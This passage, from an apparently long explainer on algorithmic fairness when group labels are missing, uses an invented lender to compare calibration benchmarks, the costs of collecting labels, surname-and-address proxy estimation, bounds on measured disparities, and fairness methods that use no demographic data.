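| Training, validation and decision time | 2 | 7 | Group as an input (5 of 7) |
| Training and validation | 1 | 3 | Group-robust calibration training (3 of 3) |
| Validation | 3 | 7 | Group-robust calibrator (4 of 7) |
| None | 10 | 10 | Tuning for accuracy (3 of 10) |

And for neural networks:

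| Group labels needed | Methods tested | Datasets where optimal | Method most often best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and decision time | 2 | 8 | Group as an input (4 of 8) |
| Training and validation | 2 | 7 | Group-robust calibration training (4 of 7) |
| Validation | 3 | 1 | Group-robust calibrator (1 of 1) |
| None | 12 | 10 | Multicalibration (4 of 10) |

With boosted trees, validation labels alone reduced the error on seven datasets, and labelling the training data as well reduced it further on only three. With neural networks, validation labels helped on one dataset, while training labels helped on seven, including all six from the American Community Survey.

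Hsu and colleagues conclude that methods without group labels don't consistently beat simply tuning the model for accuracy. For boosted trees, tuning for accuracy was the best method without group labels on only three datasets, but no other such method was best more often. They suggest that ordinary calibration mainly helps the largest group, while the worst error is usually in a smaller one.

The choice of model mattered as much as the intervention. Averaged over all ten datasets, every boosted-tree method was more accurate (77.1% to 78.6%) than every neural-network method (75.3% to 76.5%). Boosted trees without an intervention also often had a lower worst-group calibration error than networks with one. A lender with tabular data should therefore try a better base model before it collects group labels.

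### How much the counts prove

The level without group labels is automatically optimal on all ten datasets because no method can use less group data. This result does not measure how well the methods at that level work.

The unequal number of methods also affects the counts. The best of ten methods will look better than a single method by luck alone. If all the methods were equally good, each would have the same chance of coming first. This gives the number of datasets on which each level would be optimal by luck:

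| Group labels needed | Trees, by luck | Trees, actual | Networks, by luck | Networks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and decision time | 1.3 | 7 | 1.1 | 8 |
| Training and validation | 0.7 | 3 | 1.2 | 7 |
| Validation | 2.3 | 7 | 2.0 | 1 |

Except for validation labels for neural networks, the counts are well above what chance would produce, so the evidence that group labels help is stronger than it first appears. The count of three for boosted trees comes from only one training method, and a wider search might have raised it.

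Six of the ten datasets come from the same survey and the same states, so the ten are not independent tests. Results on the four smaller datasets varied much more between trials. The smallest group in the COMPAS training data has six people, which implies about two in the test data.

Small groups can also seem badly calibrated by chance. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Meta, gives a formula for the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show in a finite sample. With a repayment rate of 90%, this error would be about 2.1% for the lender's 500 test borrowers in group B and 0.7% for the 5,400 in group A, and no intervention could remove it. Worst-group calibration error is the highest error of any group, with no adjustment for group size, so it will often be group B's even if the model is equally well calibrated for both groups.

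Hsu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other measures of calibration error. They report that the advantage of boosted trees reversed under one of them, but the published tables are identical for all three measures. A copying mistake seems likely, so these tables are poor evidence that the counts hold for other measures.

The group data axis records only the stages at which a method uses group labels. It treats 500 labelled validation records the same as 20,000, and it leaves out the labelled test data needed to evaluate every method. It also places separate calibrators for each group at the highest level, although they need no group labels in the training data. The counts don't show the size of an improvement, because a level is optimal whether it reduces the error by three points or by a hundredth of a point.

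The benchmark covers only predictive parity, which is usually compatible with accuracy. Using ethnicity as an input can correct scores that are too high or too low for one group, but it does not push approval rates together and can move them further apart. The lender therefore cannot assume that the benchmark's most successful method would close its five-point gap.

### What newer benchmarks add

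Two later papers, *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) and *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), support the finding that calibration methods without group labels achieve little. They count as one piece of evidence because both rely on the same study by Hansen and colleagues. That study found that, on some tasks, ordinary calibration gave better results across subgroups than setting data aside for multicalibration, which corrects predictions for many overlapping subgroups.

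On 11 datasets, the multicalibration method of Tax and colleagues reduced the worst subgroup's calibration error by an average of 56%, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. Their method needs group data at decision time because it takes the features that define the groups as inputs, including race and gender on most of the datasets. Its advantage over isotonic regression, which uses no group data, therefore agrees with the earlier benchmark. Tax and colleagues also started from logistic regression, a simple model that leaves more error to correct than boosted trees would. On a dataset of credit card defaults, the closest to the lender's situation, the reduction was only 4%.

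The benefit of group labels varies for other measures. *FairNet* (2025) tested versions of one method with no labels, with some labels in training, and with labels in both training and testing. Worst-group accuracy and equalised odds generally improved with more labels.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) found a much smaller benefit from true group labels. Its method adapts networks already trained on many other tables. Across five tabular benchmarks, worst-group accuracy averaged 73.7% with true group labels and 72.6% with estimated groups. Group DRO with true labels reached 71.8%, so a stronger model more than made up for the missing labels.

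*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs of 90.9% for its standard method and 89.3% for a version that uses no group labels in training or validation. The standard method reached 89.8% with about 60 reference images. The version without group labels works well only if the validation data resemble the people the model will later serve.

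Some methods that need no group labels outperform methods that use them. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) describes a method that needs no group labels in training or validation. It consistently had higher worst-group accuracy than two methods that use group labels to choose their settings, including Just Train Twice. Those two methods would therefore not be on a data-bias frontier that measures bias by worst-group accuracy.

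Other results for methods that train without group labels still depend on group labels for validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose the final version of every method it compared by worst-group accuracy, which takes group labels to compute. But validation can require few labels. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) used group labels for only 3% to 15% of the validation data, depending on the dataset, and did better than earlier methods that need few or no group labels in training.

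### The lender's own frontier

The lender's best choice depends on its own data and costs, so it should measure each plan itself. An intervention can also increase unfairness. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested corrections to a system that identifies students who may need support. Calibration reduced the gap in true positive rates between genders from 5.5 points to 3.5, but some other corrections widened gaps for already disadvantaged groups.

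To use cost as the axis, the lender needs a price for each kind of label. Suppose a label costs $5 for a past applicant, whom the lender has to contact, and $1 for a new applicant, who answers a question on the form. The lender expects 50,000 new applicants before it replaces the model. For every plan, it measures the gap in approval rates on the same 20,000 labelled past applicants. The profit column shows how much profit the lender would give up on the new applicants, as a multiple of what it earns on one good loan.

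| Plan | Labels needed | Label cost | Profit lost | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | None | $0 | 0 | 5.4 points |
| Equal approval rates in North and South | None | $0 | 200 | 0.4 points |
| Choose among 20 models | 4,000 past | $20,000 | 10 | 4.3 points |
| Retrain with a correction | 2,000 past | $10,000 | 30 | 3.1 points |
| Retrain with a correction | 4,000 past | $20,000 | 45 | 2.0 points |
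| Retrain with a correction | 8,000 past | $40,000 | 60 | 1.1 points |
| Separate cut-offs | 8,000 past, 50,000 new | $90,000 | 25 | 0.7 points |

Equal approval rates by district would beat every other plan if only label cost and the gap mattered, so the lender also needs a limit on lost profit. A limit of 100 lost good loans, for example, would rule out this plan.

Choosing among 20 models is not on the frontier either, because retraining with 2,000 labels costs half as much and leaves a smaller gap. If the axis showed stages instead of dollars, choosing among models would be on the frontier, since it uses labels only for validation. The other five plans are on the frontier.

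The first 2,000 labels reduce the gap by 2.3 points, at about $4,300 a point. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 labels costs about $9,100 a point, and going from 4,000 to 8,000 costs about $22,200 a point. Separate cut-offs cost another $50,000 and reduce the gap by 0.4 points, or $125,000 a point. If the lender is willing to pay up to $25,000 a point, it should retrain with 8,000 labels.

Before paying for a small improvement, the lender should check that it isn't due to chance. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) plots the accuracy-fairness curve of a single model on two samples of the COMPAS data. Purely by chance, the model seemed clearly less fair on one sample at accuracies between 62% and 66%. If two of the lender's plans disagree on 3% of applicants, the difference between their measured gaps has a typical error of about 0.4 points. The apparent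 advantage of separate cut-offs over retraining with 8,000 labels could therefore easily be due to chance.

Taufiq and colleagues also show how to draw the accuracy-fairness curve by training one neural network that takes the strength of the correction as an input. This requires at most a tenth of the computation needed to train a separate model for each strength. They then calculate a range for the smallest gap achievable at each level of accuracy. If a plan's gap lies above that range, a better model probably exists.

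The frontier depends on what labels cost. If new applicants had already given their ethnicity for another purpose, and the lender could lawfully use it, separate cut-offs would cost $40,000 in labels, the same as retraining with 8,000 labels. They would also save the profit on 35 good loans, or $17,500 at $500 a loan. That saving is too small to justify paying $50,000 for the new applicants' labels, but it is a good reason to use those labels if they are free.

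The 20,000 labels for measuring the gap cost $100,000, more than the labels for any of the plans. The lender needs them to know its gap precisely, even if it doesn't change the model. It also has to budget for a fresh sample to test the plan it chooses.

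## Filling in missing group labels with estimates

The lender could estimate ethnicity from the surnames and addresses already on file instead of paying $100,000 to ask 20,000 past applicants. Estimates are cheap and cover everyone, including people who would decline to answer. However, their errors are often related to the decisions the lender wants to check, and adding more records does not remove these errors.

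### Estimating ethnicity from surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) combines how common a surname is in each group with where each group lives. In the US, both figures come from the census. Suppose 150 of the lender's 100,000 applicants share a surname, 60 of them in group B and 90 in group A. The surname alone gives each of them a 40% chance of belonging to group B. The South is home to 70% of group B and 20% of group A, so for someone with this surname who lives there, Bayes' rule gives

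P(B | surname, South) = (60 × 0.7) / (60 × 0.7 + 90 × 0.2) = 42/60 = 70%

For someone with the same surname in the North, the chance is 18/90, or 20%.

The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. It would be inaccurate if the group B families with this surname had mostly settled in the North. A lender that uses census figures also assumes that its applicants resemble the population. If people in group B were half as likely as people in group A to apply for a loan, a census-based estimate of 70% for the chance that an applicant is in group B should be 54%.

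US lenders generally may not ask about race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators have relied on such estimates. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*). Mortgage lenders do record race, so researchers can compare estimated disparities with true ones. Studies of mortgage data found that the estimates tended to exaggerate the disparity.

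### Why hard labels distort a disparity

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) traces the exaggeration to auditors' usual practice of turning each probability into a hard label. They put a person in group B if the estimated chance exceeds a cut-off such as 50%. With a higher cut-off, they leave out people who don't clearly belong to either group.

In the first example, 100 people live in a rich neighbourhood and 100 in a poor one. Group A makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. With hard labels, everyone in the rich neighbourhood counts as group A and everyone in the poor one as group B, so the gap becomes 100 points. The 30 members of group B who were approved count as approvals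 for group A.

In the second example, the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood. It approves 80% of group B and 70% of group A in the rich neighbourhood, and 30% of group B and 20% of group A in the poor one. Group A's overall approval rate is still 10 points higher because most of group B lives in the poor neighbourhood, but the gap estimated from hard labels is 46 points.

Chen and colleagues then studied real mortgage applications, estimating race from location alone. Hard labels generally overstated the gap, and the size of the error depended strongly on the cut-off. An auditor could therefore make the same lender look better or worse by changing the cut-off.

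One proposed alternative uses the probabilities as weights. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group B counts as 0.7 of a person in group B and 0.3 in group A. This measures the gap between the groups correctly if people with the same surname and address get the same treatment whatever their group. On the mortgage data, it tended to understate the gap.

### Two estimates that can bracket the true gap

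Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, pair the weighted estimate with a second one that often errs in the opposite direction. Let R be 1 if the lender refuses a person and 0 if not, and let b be the person's estimated chance of belonging to group B:

probabilistic estimate = Σ bR / Σ b − Σ (1 − b)R / Σ (1 − b)

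linear estimate = Cov(R, b) / Var(b)

The linear estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to refusals against b. It is the projected rise in the refusal rate from people who certainly belong to group A to people who certainly belong to group B.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 applicants each, and the lender knows only the neighbourhood and the share of group B in it.

| Neighbourhood | Share in group B | Group B refused | Group A refused | All refused |
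|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | 75% | 79% |
| Second | 20% | 75% | 70% | 71% |

The true refusal rates are 79% in group B and 71% in group A, a gap of 8 points. The probabilistic estimate for group B is 0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 71% = 77.4%, and for group A it is 72.6%, a gap of 4.8 points. The linear estimate is the difference in refusal rates between neighbourhoods divided by the difference in b, which is 8/0.6 = 13.3 points.

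Elzayn and colleagues prove that, with large samples and accurate probabilities, the errors are

probabilistic estimate = true gap − average Cov(R, B | b) / Var(B)

linear estimate = true gap + average Cov(R, b | B) / Var(b)

where B is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else. The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, the lender refuses members of group B more often. Here it is 0.008, and dividing by 0.25 gives an error of 3.2 points. The second is positive if, within each true group, the lender refuses people with a higher b more often. Here it is 0.0048, and dividing by 0.09 gives an error of 5.3 points.

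If both covariances are positive, the probabilistic estimate is too low and the linear one too high, so the true gap lies between them. If both are negative, the reverse is true. If the signs differ, the estimates are either both too high or both too low. This happens in Chen and colleagues' second example, where the lender favours group B within a neighbourhood but refuses more people in the neighbourhood where most of group B lives. The estimates are 18.4 and 115 points, and the true gap is 10.

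A lender can't calculate either covariance from estimates alone, so it needs some true labels:

1. Ask a random sample of applicants for their ethnicity.
2. Among sampled people with similar values of b, check whether the lender refused group B more often than group A.
3. Within each true group, check whether the lender refused people with a higher b more often.
4. If both answers point the same way, calculate the two estimates from all the records, and widen the range to allow for sampling error.

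With 1,500 true labels in the two-neighbourhood case, each covariance has about a 96% chance of having the right sign. But an auditor could also use those labels to measure the gap directly, with a margin of about 4.4 points either way. That range is about as wide as the one from 4.8 to 13.3, so the estimates add little here.

They add more when the proxy is stronger. With accurate probabilities, the probabilistic estimate equals the linear one multiplied by Var(b)/Var(B), which measures how well the proxy separates the groups. This ratio is 0.36 for the two neighbourhoods. It would be 1 for a perfect proxy, making the two estimates equal.

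For the invented lender's two districts, the ratio is only 0.12. The probabilistic estimate matches the true difference of 5 points exactly because the lender treats people from the same district alike, but the linear estimate is 41.7 points. If the lender also approved group B less often than group A within each district, the probabilistic estimate would miss 88% of that extra difference.

### The voter-data experiment

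Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on voter records from six southern US states that ask voters for their race. They trained a model for each state to predict who voted in 2016, and measured disparities between Black and other voters in predicted turnout, true positive rates and false positive rates. They estimated race from first names, surnames and small census areas. Each test used 150,000 people, with true race labels for only 1,500 (1%).

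The range contained the true disparity every time, after allowing for sampling error. It was on average 3.8 times, and up to 5.5 times, narrower than the range from an earlier method by Kallus and colleagues that does not use true labels linked to decisions. The new range almost always showed which group was worse off, while the earlier one consistently ran from about −50 to 50 points, which was too wide to show this.

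The gain was smaller on the COMPAS data, where Elzayn and colleagues had only 1,226 test records and used true labels for half of them. Their range was 1.7 times narrower on average.

Training can apply the same idea by minimising the model's error while keeping the linear estimate below a chosen limit, and using the labelled sample to keep both covariances the same sign. The true disparity then cannot exceed the linear estimate.

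In Florida, ordinary training produced disparities of 21 to 29 points. The researchers set limits between 4 and 10 points for each of the three measures, and their method met all 12 on new data. Training on only the 1,500 labelled people met none, and two other methods together met one. At the same limit, the new method lost up to five percentage points less accuracy than the alternatives, but not consistently. On COMPAS, it met 34 of 36 limits, while a competitor that was more accurate on two of the three measures met only three of them.

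Simulations suggest that training on the labelled people alone can be enough when the data is simple and many labels are available. With 50 features, this approach still failed to meet the limit when 10,000 of the 50,000 records had labels. Using estimates is risky when the labelled sample is very small, because covariances that have the right sign in the sample may not have it among everyone else.

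The labelled sample can come from existing records instead of a survey. The US tax authority does not record race, so researchers studying its audits matched some taxpayers to voter records that list race, from a few states. Matching gives true labels, but voters in those states may differ from other taxpayers.

### When no person appears in both datasets

Sometimes an auditor has no data linking decisions to group labels. A lender's file might contain neighbourhoods and decisions, while a census table contains neighbourhoods and ethnicity. Kallus and colleagues prove that two such datasets usually can't determine the disparity, however large they are, so they calculate the full range of disparities consistent with both, an approach statisticians call partial identification.

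In the two-neighbourhood case, each neighbourhood has 100 people. The first has 79 refusals and 80 members of group B, so between 59 and 79 members of group B must have been refused. The second has 71 refusals and 20 members of group B, so anywhere from 0 to 20 of them could have been refused. Group B's overall refusal rate is therefore between 59% and 99%, and group A's falls from 91% to 51% as group B's rises. The gap, group B's rate minus group A's, could be anywhere from −32 points, which would favour group B, to 48 points.

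The table gives this range and the other estimates for all four examples. Positive numbers mean that group B is worse off.

| Example | True gap | Hard labels | Probabilistic | Linear | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first | 40 | 100 | 40 | 250 | 40 only |
| Chen and colleagues, second | 10 | 46 | 18.4 | 115 | −14 to 94 |
| Two neighbourhoods | 8 | 8 | 4.8 | 13.3 | −32 to 48 |
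| Invented lender, by district | 5 | None | 5 | 41.7 | −62 to 33 |

The hard labels give the right result for the two neighbourhoods only because two errors cancel out. In the invented lender's case, group B is a minority in both districts, so hard labels would count everyone as group A and produce no result.

The range shrinks to a single number when, in every neighbourhood, either everyone belongs to the same group or everyone gets the same decision, as in the first example. Otherwise, only better proxies or extra assumptions can narrow it, such as the assumption that refusal rates change gradually between similar places. Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate without such support "fundamentally spurious". Their ranges are cautious because they include extreme cases, such as a lender that refuses nobody from group B in one neighbourhood. An auditor who considers that impossible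 can rule it out, but has to defend the assumption.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, extend this approach to datasets that are inconsistent with each other. In their example, a bank knows its customers' savings and occupations, and a census shows the ethnic make-up of each occupation, but the bank's customers may have a different mix of occupations from the population. The researchers keep the census figures fixed and require only that savings vary with occupation as they do in the bank's data. They list up to 10,000 combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit, and calculate the disparity under each.

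In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true disparity in favourable decisions, but it was 57 points wide on average. The average over all the combinations was only 0.2 points too low across the simulations, because errors in individual cases largely cancelled out. Those errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, three times the size of the lender's gap.

A wide range of possible values can still be conclusive if the disparity is large. On the US census data, every possible ratio of women's favourable-outcome rate to men's was below the common cut-off of 0.8. So far, the method handles only three yes-or-no variables, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

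### Whether weak proxies are enough

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, argue that an auditor doesn't need accurate guesses about which group each person belongs to. They agree that using the guesses directly can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is, but say that an auditor who knows how often the guesses are wrong can correct the measured disparity.

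Suppose a lender refuses 71% of applicants in group A and 79% in group B. The groups are the same size, and a proxy assigns 30% of each to the wrong group, regardless of the lender's decision. The people it assigns to group B then have a refusal rate of 0.7 × 79% + 0.3 × 71% = 76.6%, and those it assigns to group A have a rate of 73.4%. The measured gap is 3.2 percentage points. Dividing it by 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 gives the true gap of 8 points.

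Zhu and colleagues show that three suitable proxies are enough to measure fairness accurately without true labels. In the simple case where proxies make independent errors, how often two of them agree depends on both their error rates. Three proxies give three pairwise agreement rates, which can be enough to work out the three unknown error rates, whereas two proxies give only one agreement rate for two unknowns.

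Kallus and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they assume nothing about the errors. The correction above works only if the errors are unrelated to the decision within each group. Address-based guesses often fail this condition, since members of group B who live in rich areas are more likely both to get a loan and to be mistaken for group A. Guesses based on surname and on address could also be wrong about the same people, which would make them agree too often and seem more accurate than they are.

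Dividing by 0.4 to correct the estimate also multiplies its sampling error by 2.5, so the auditor needs about six times as many records for the same precision. A lender with 100,000 decisions on file can supply that many.

### Labels that are wrong, or missing more often in one group

Errors in group labels also affect training. If a lender trained its model to keep the gap below two points using the labels that were 30% wrong, the true gap could be five points. Shah, Shen and colleagues found this problem in *Group Fairness with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* when they trained models to predict crime rates with noise added to the sensitive attribute. Ordinary fairness training could not reduce the true disparity below a certain level, however strict the limit.

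To address this, they draw several random samples from the uncertain labels and require the model to meet the fairness limit on each sample as well as on the full set. This keeps the model from meeting the limit only because of a lucky set of labels. The resulting model was nearly as fair as one trained with true labels and lost little accuracy. They also prove that in some cases the stricter limits don't reduce accuracy, because the most accurate model already satisfies them.

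Missing labels cause a different error if one group is less willing to answer. Suppose the lender asks all its applicants, and 60% of group A answer but only 20% of group B. If answering depends only on group, the approval rates among those who answer are still 30% and 25%, so the measured gap is correct. But a model that learns from these answers to fill in the missing labels would badly underestimate how many of the remaining applicants belong to group B. In the South, for example, group B makes up 28% of all applicants, but only 11% of those who answer and 44% of those who don't.

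Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics*, train a model that estimates each group's rate of non-response along with people's groups and outcomes. They keep the probabilities instead of rounding them to hard labels, and average the disparity over 100 random ways of filling in the gaps. To reduce the disparity, training can change the predictions but not the estimates of people's groups. Otherwise, training could lower the measured disparity by changing people's estimated groups without making the predictions fairer.

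The researchers hid labels in the US census data and in photographs of celebrities, at rates of up to 40% in one group and 80% in the other. At the same accuracy, their method generally left smaller gaps in error rates than competing methods that also lacked the hidden labels. Its estimates of the non-response rates were only rough. For gender in the census data, it estimated 43% and 86% when the true rates were 40% and 80%. When the true rates were 20% and 40%, it estimated 32% and 35%, missing most of the difference between the groups.

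### Inferred race in advertising audits

Estimated labels can also hide a disparity. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) studies audits of how social media platforms choose who sees an advert. The auditor targets two adverts at the same audience at the same time, for example one for a job and one that should appeal equally to everybody. If Black users make up a smaller share of the people who see the first than of those who see the second, the platform's algorithm is probably responsible.

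The auditor needs an audience that is half Black and half white, and often has to infer race to build it. Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 voters in North Carolina with a cut-off of 50%, which Meta also uses in a system for reducing bias in its adverts. About half of the people it labelled Black were not Black, and 18% of those it labelled white were not white. Raising the cut-off to 70% reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black only from 47% to 38%. If the probabilities had been accurate, fewer than 30% of the labels above that cut-off would have been wrong. Elzayn and colleagues' method also depends on accurate probabilities, so a lender should check them against true labels before using it.

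Suppose a platform shows a job advert to 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of white users. In a correctly labelled audience, Black users would make up 43.5% of viewers instead of 50%, a skew of 6.5 points. With the North Carolina error rates, and counting everyone who is not Black as white, the auditor would measure a skew of about 2.2 points.

Hard labels exaggerated the gap in mortgage lending because the people with wrong labels tend to live in places where approval rates are unusual for their group. In advert delivery, hard labels reduce the gap. Imana and colleagues assume that a wrong label is unrelated to whether the platform shows someone the advert, so the errors only mix the two groups together. Under that assumption, they prove that the errors always understate a real skew and never create one.

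They also provide a correction that needs only the totals a platform reports. It uses known error rates to estimate how many Black and white users saw each advert. In simulations with an audience of 10,000, the corrected audit detected skews that the uncorrected audit missed, in which the advert reached Black users at about 74% to 92% of the normal rate. But the correction treats the error rates as exact and doesn't allow for the extra sampling error it introduces, so it could also raise more false alarms. The researchers have not tested it on real adverts.

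Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which estimates based on inferred race sometimes overstated and sometimes understated disparities, but were still useful for finding which group was worse off. Knowing which group is worse off is not enough for a lender that needs to know whether its gap is two points or five.

### Predicting sex, age and race from X-rays

X-rays, like names and addresses, can be proxies for race. Models can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, even a poor-quality one. A model's output may therefore still depend on race after a hospital deletes race from its records.

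*FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) uses such predictions to reduce disparities in a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. It trains a small classifier to predict a patient's age group, sex and race from the model's internal representation of the image. It then adjusts the model to make the classifier's predictions worse while keeping the reports as accurate as possible. The two steps alternate throughout training, much as in the early census experiments with a network that hides gender.

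They compared patients who differed in one attribute but shared the other two. On a score for clinically important errors, the gap between racial groups was 4.8 points, down from 6.3 with the strongest existing model, and the gap between age groups was 12.9, down from 17.3. The main results use a score that divides overall quality by one plus the gap, so a model can improve its score by writing better reports for everyone without narrowing the gap.

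The researchers trained the classifier on patients' true age, sex and race and removed every record that lacked them, so this method does not replace missing labels. A hospital could in principle use such a classifier to estimate labels for other patients, but it would first have to check whether the classifier's mistakes are related to the quality of the reports.

### The objection that estimating a group is an intrusion

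Someone who leaves the ethnicity question blank may not want the lender to know the answer. A lender that estimates their ethnicity from their name overrides that choice, usually without telling them. They then can't correct a wrong estimate, and the North Carolina figures suggest that wrong estimates are common. Imana and colleagues note that European data protection law may treat inferred attributes as personal data that require consent.

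Elzayn and colleagues accept that estimating people's groups raises privacy concerns, and that someone must decide who may use the estimates and which groups to define. They argue that being able to find and reduce unfair treatment is worth these risks, because a growing number of important decisions depend on models. People also have an interest in someone noticing when a model treats them unfairly.

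Zhu and colleagues prefer weak proxies to strong ones as a way to reduce the intrusion itself. A guess that is wrong 30% of the time reveals little about any one person, but thousands of such guesses can reveal a disparity. The method needs three proxies, though, and combining them weakens the protection. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right 78% of the time.

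How the lender uses the estimates matters at least as much as how accurate they are. The probabilistic and linear estimates need only totals across all applicants, so the lender could delete each person's probabilities after calculating the totals. An advertising auditor has to sort named people into groups before starting the audit. Setting someone's cut-off by their estimated ethnicity would affect them more directly, because a wrong guess could lead the lender to refuse them a loan.

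The objection is strongest when the lender could ask people which group they belong to. The lender needs true labels from a random sample anyway, to check whether its probabilities are accurate and whether the two covariances have the same sign. Having estimates for everyone may make it less inclined to collect those labels.

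## Reducing disparities with no group labels

A lender that neither asks for ethnicity nor estimates it can still look for people its model works badly for. Training produces a loss for every record, and if the model does badly on a group as a whole, that group's members will be among the records with the highest losses. Several methods use only features and outcomes to find these records and give them more weight. The methods differ in how they find the records, and so in which groups they can protect.

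### Minimising the loss of the worst-off fraction

The simplest objective counts only the people with the highest losses:

minimise, over models, the average loss of the worst-off fraction α of people

If α is 10%, no group that makes up at least a tenth of the population can have a higher average loss than the worst-off tenth. This holds even if nobody knows who belongs to the group.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a smoother version:

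minimise C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η, with C = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

People whose loss is below the threshold η drop out of the average, and the square gives extra weight to those far above it. Training uses a search to find the η that makes the total smallest. The total is an upper bound on the average loss of any group of size α or more. It is close to the worst group's true loss only if losses vary much more between groups than within them.

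Hashimoto and colleagues studied services that lose the users they serve badly, which leaves the next model with even less data about those users. In their simulation, two groups started at the same size and users left in proportion to the model's errors. With ordinary training, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while their method kept it at about 80%. They also had 1,000 people retype tweets with an autocomplete system. For tweets in African-American English, their method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of people willing to keep using the system from 70% to 85%.

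But they call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people it protects may not match any group known to suffer discrimination.

### When the worst-off people have the wrong outcome on file

Suppose a lender has 1,000 borrowers, 900 in group A and 100 in group B. All of them repaid, but 8% of each group were recorded as defaults because of a clerical error. The model gives borrowers in group A a 95% chance of repaying and borrowers in group B a 60% chance. The loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the recorded outcome.

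| Borrowers | Number | Loss for each |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, wrong outcome | 72 | 3.00 |
| Group B, wrong outcome | 8 | 0.92 |
| Group B, right outcome | 92 | 0.51 |
| Group A, right outcome | 828 | 0.05 |

The worst-off tenth consists of all 80 people with wrong outcomes and 20 others from group B. The wrong outcomes account for 96% of its loss. The next table shows how the objective changes if the lender changes the model.

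| Model | Chance given to group A | Chance given to group B | Loss of the worst-off tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 95% | 60% | 2.33 |
| Group B corrected | 95% | 95% | 2.41 |
| Group A treated like group B | 60% | 60% | 0.84 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |

Correcting the unfair treatment of group B makes the objective worse, and treating group A just as badly improves it greatly. The model that does best on the objective gives everybody a 50% chance, because the method protects the records with clerical errors rather than group B.

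Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can easily resemble a minority group, and leave open whether any method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. The 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues raises the same problem and describes a partial remedy, which is to give extra weight to a region of the data only if its error rate is significantly high. This reduces the influence of chance errors but cannot guarantee fairness for a particular demographic group.

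The problem can arise even if every record is correct. In the main example, 2,950 of the lender's 29,500 borrowers defaulted. If the model gives everyone a 90% chance of repaying, the worst-off tenth are exactly the defaulters. Group B makes up 8.5% of the defaulters and 8.5% of all borrowers, so giving the worst-off extra weight doesn't help group B in particular.

### Blind Pareto fairness

A model that counts only the worst-off can serve everyone else worse than it needs to. Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, avoid this by giving each person at least a small weight:

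minimise, over models, the maximum over weights w of (1/nρ) × Σ wᵢ × lossᵢ

subject to ε ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 and an average weight of ρ

Here n is the number of people, ρ is the size of the smallest group to protect, and ε is a small number such as 0.01. Training alternates between raising the weights of people with high losses, within these limits, and retraining the model with the new weights. The resulting model is Pareto-optimal in how well it serves the different parts of the population. Like the previous method, this one covers any group of size ρ or more, including groups defined partly by their outcomes.

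Martinez and colleagues also prove that a model can't protect arbitrarily small groups in this way. For a yes-or-no outcome and standard losses, the critical size is

ρ* = 2 × average of min(P(Y = 1 | x), P(Y = 0 | x))

which is twice the error rate of the best possible model. At or below this size, the solution is a coin flip. In the clerical example, the best possible model would disagree with 8% of the recorded outcomes, so the critical size is 16% and an attempt to protect every tenth of the borrowers must end in a coin flip. To protect a group that makes up 8.5% of borrowers, the main lender would need features good enough to predict repayment with less than 4.2% error, although 10% of borrowers default.

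On the US census data, the critical size was about 30%. The table shows the method's accuracy there for two ethnic groups.

| Smallest group to protect | Accuracy for white people | Accuracy for Black people |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of people | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| 35% | 65.0% | 69.7% |
| 45% | 80.2% | 88.0% |

With ρ at 15%, Black people made up 5.6% of the worst-off but 9.6% of the population, while high earners made up 51% of the worst-off and 24% of the population. High incomes are rarer and so harder to predict, and Black people in the data were less likely to have them. A group can therefore have low losses because the model correctly predicts bad outcomes for most of its members.

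Like group DRO, these methods would not close the main lender's approval gap, because the lender's error rate is no higher in group B than in group A.

### Training a second time on the first model's mistakes

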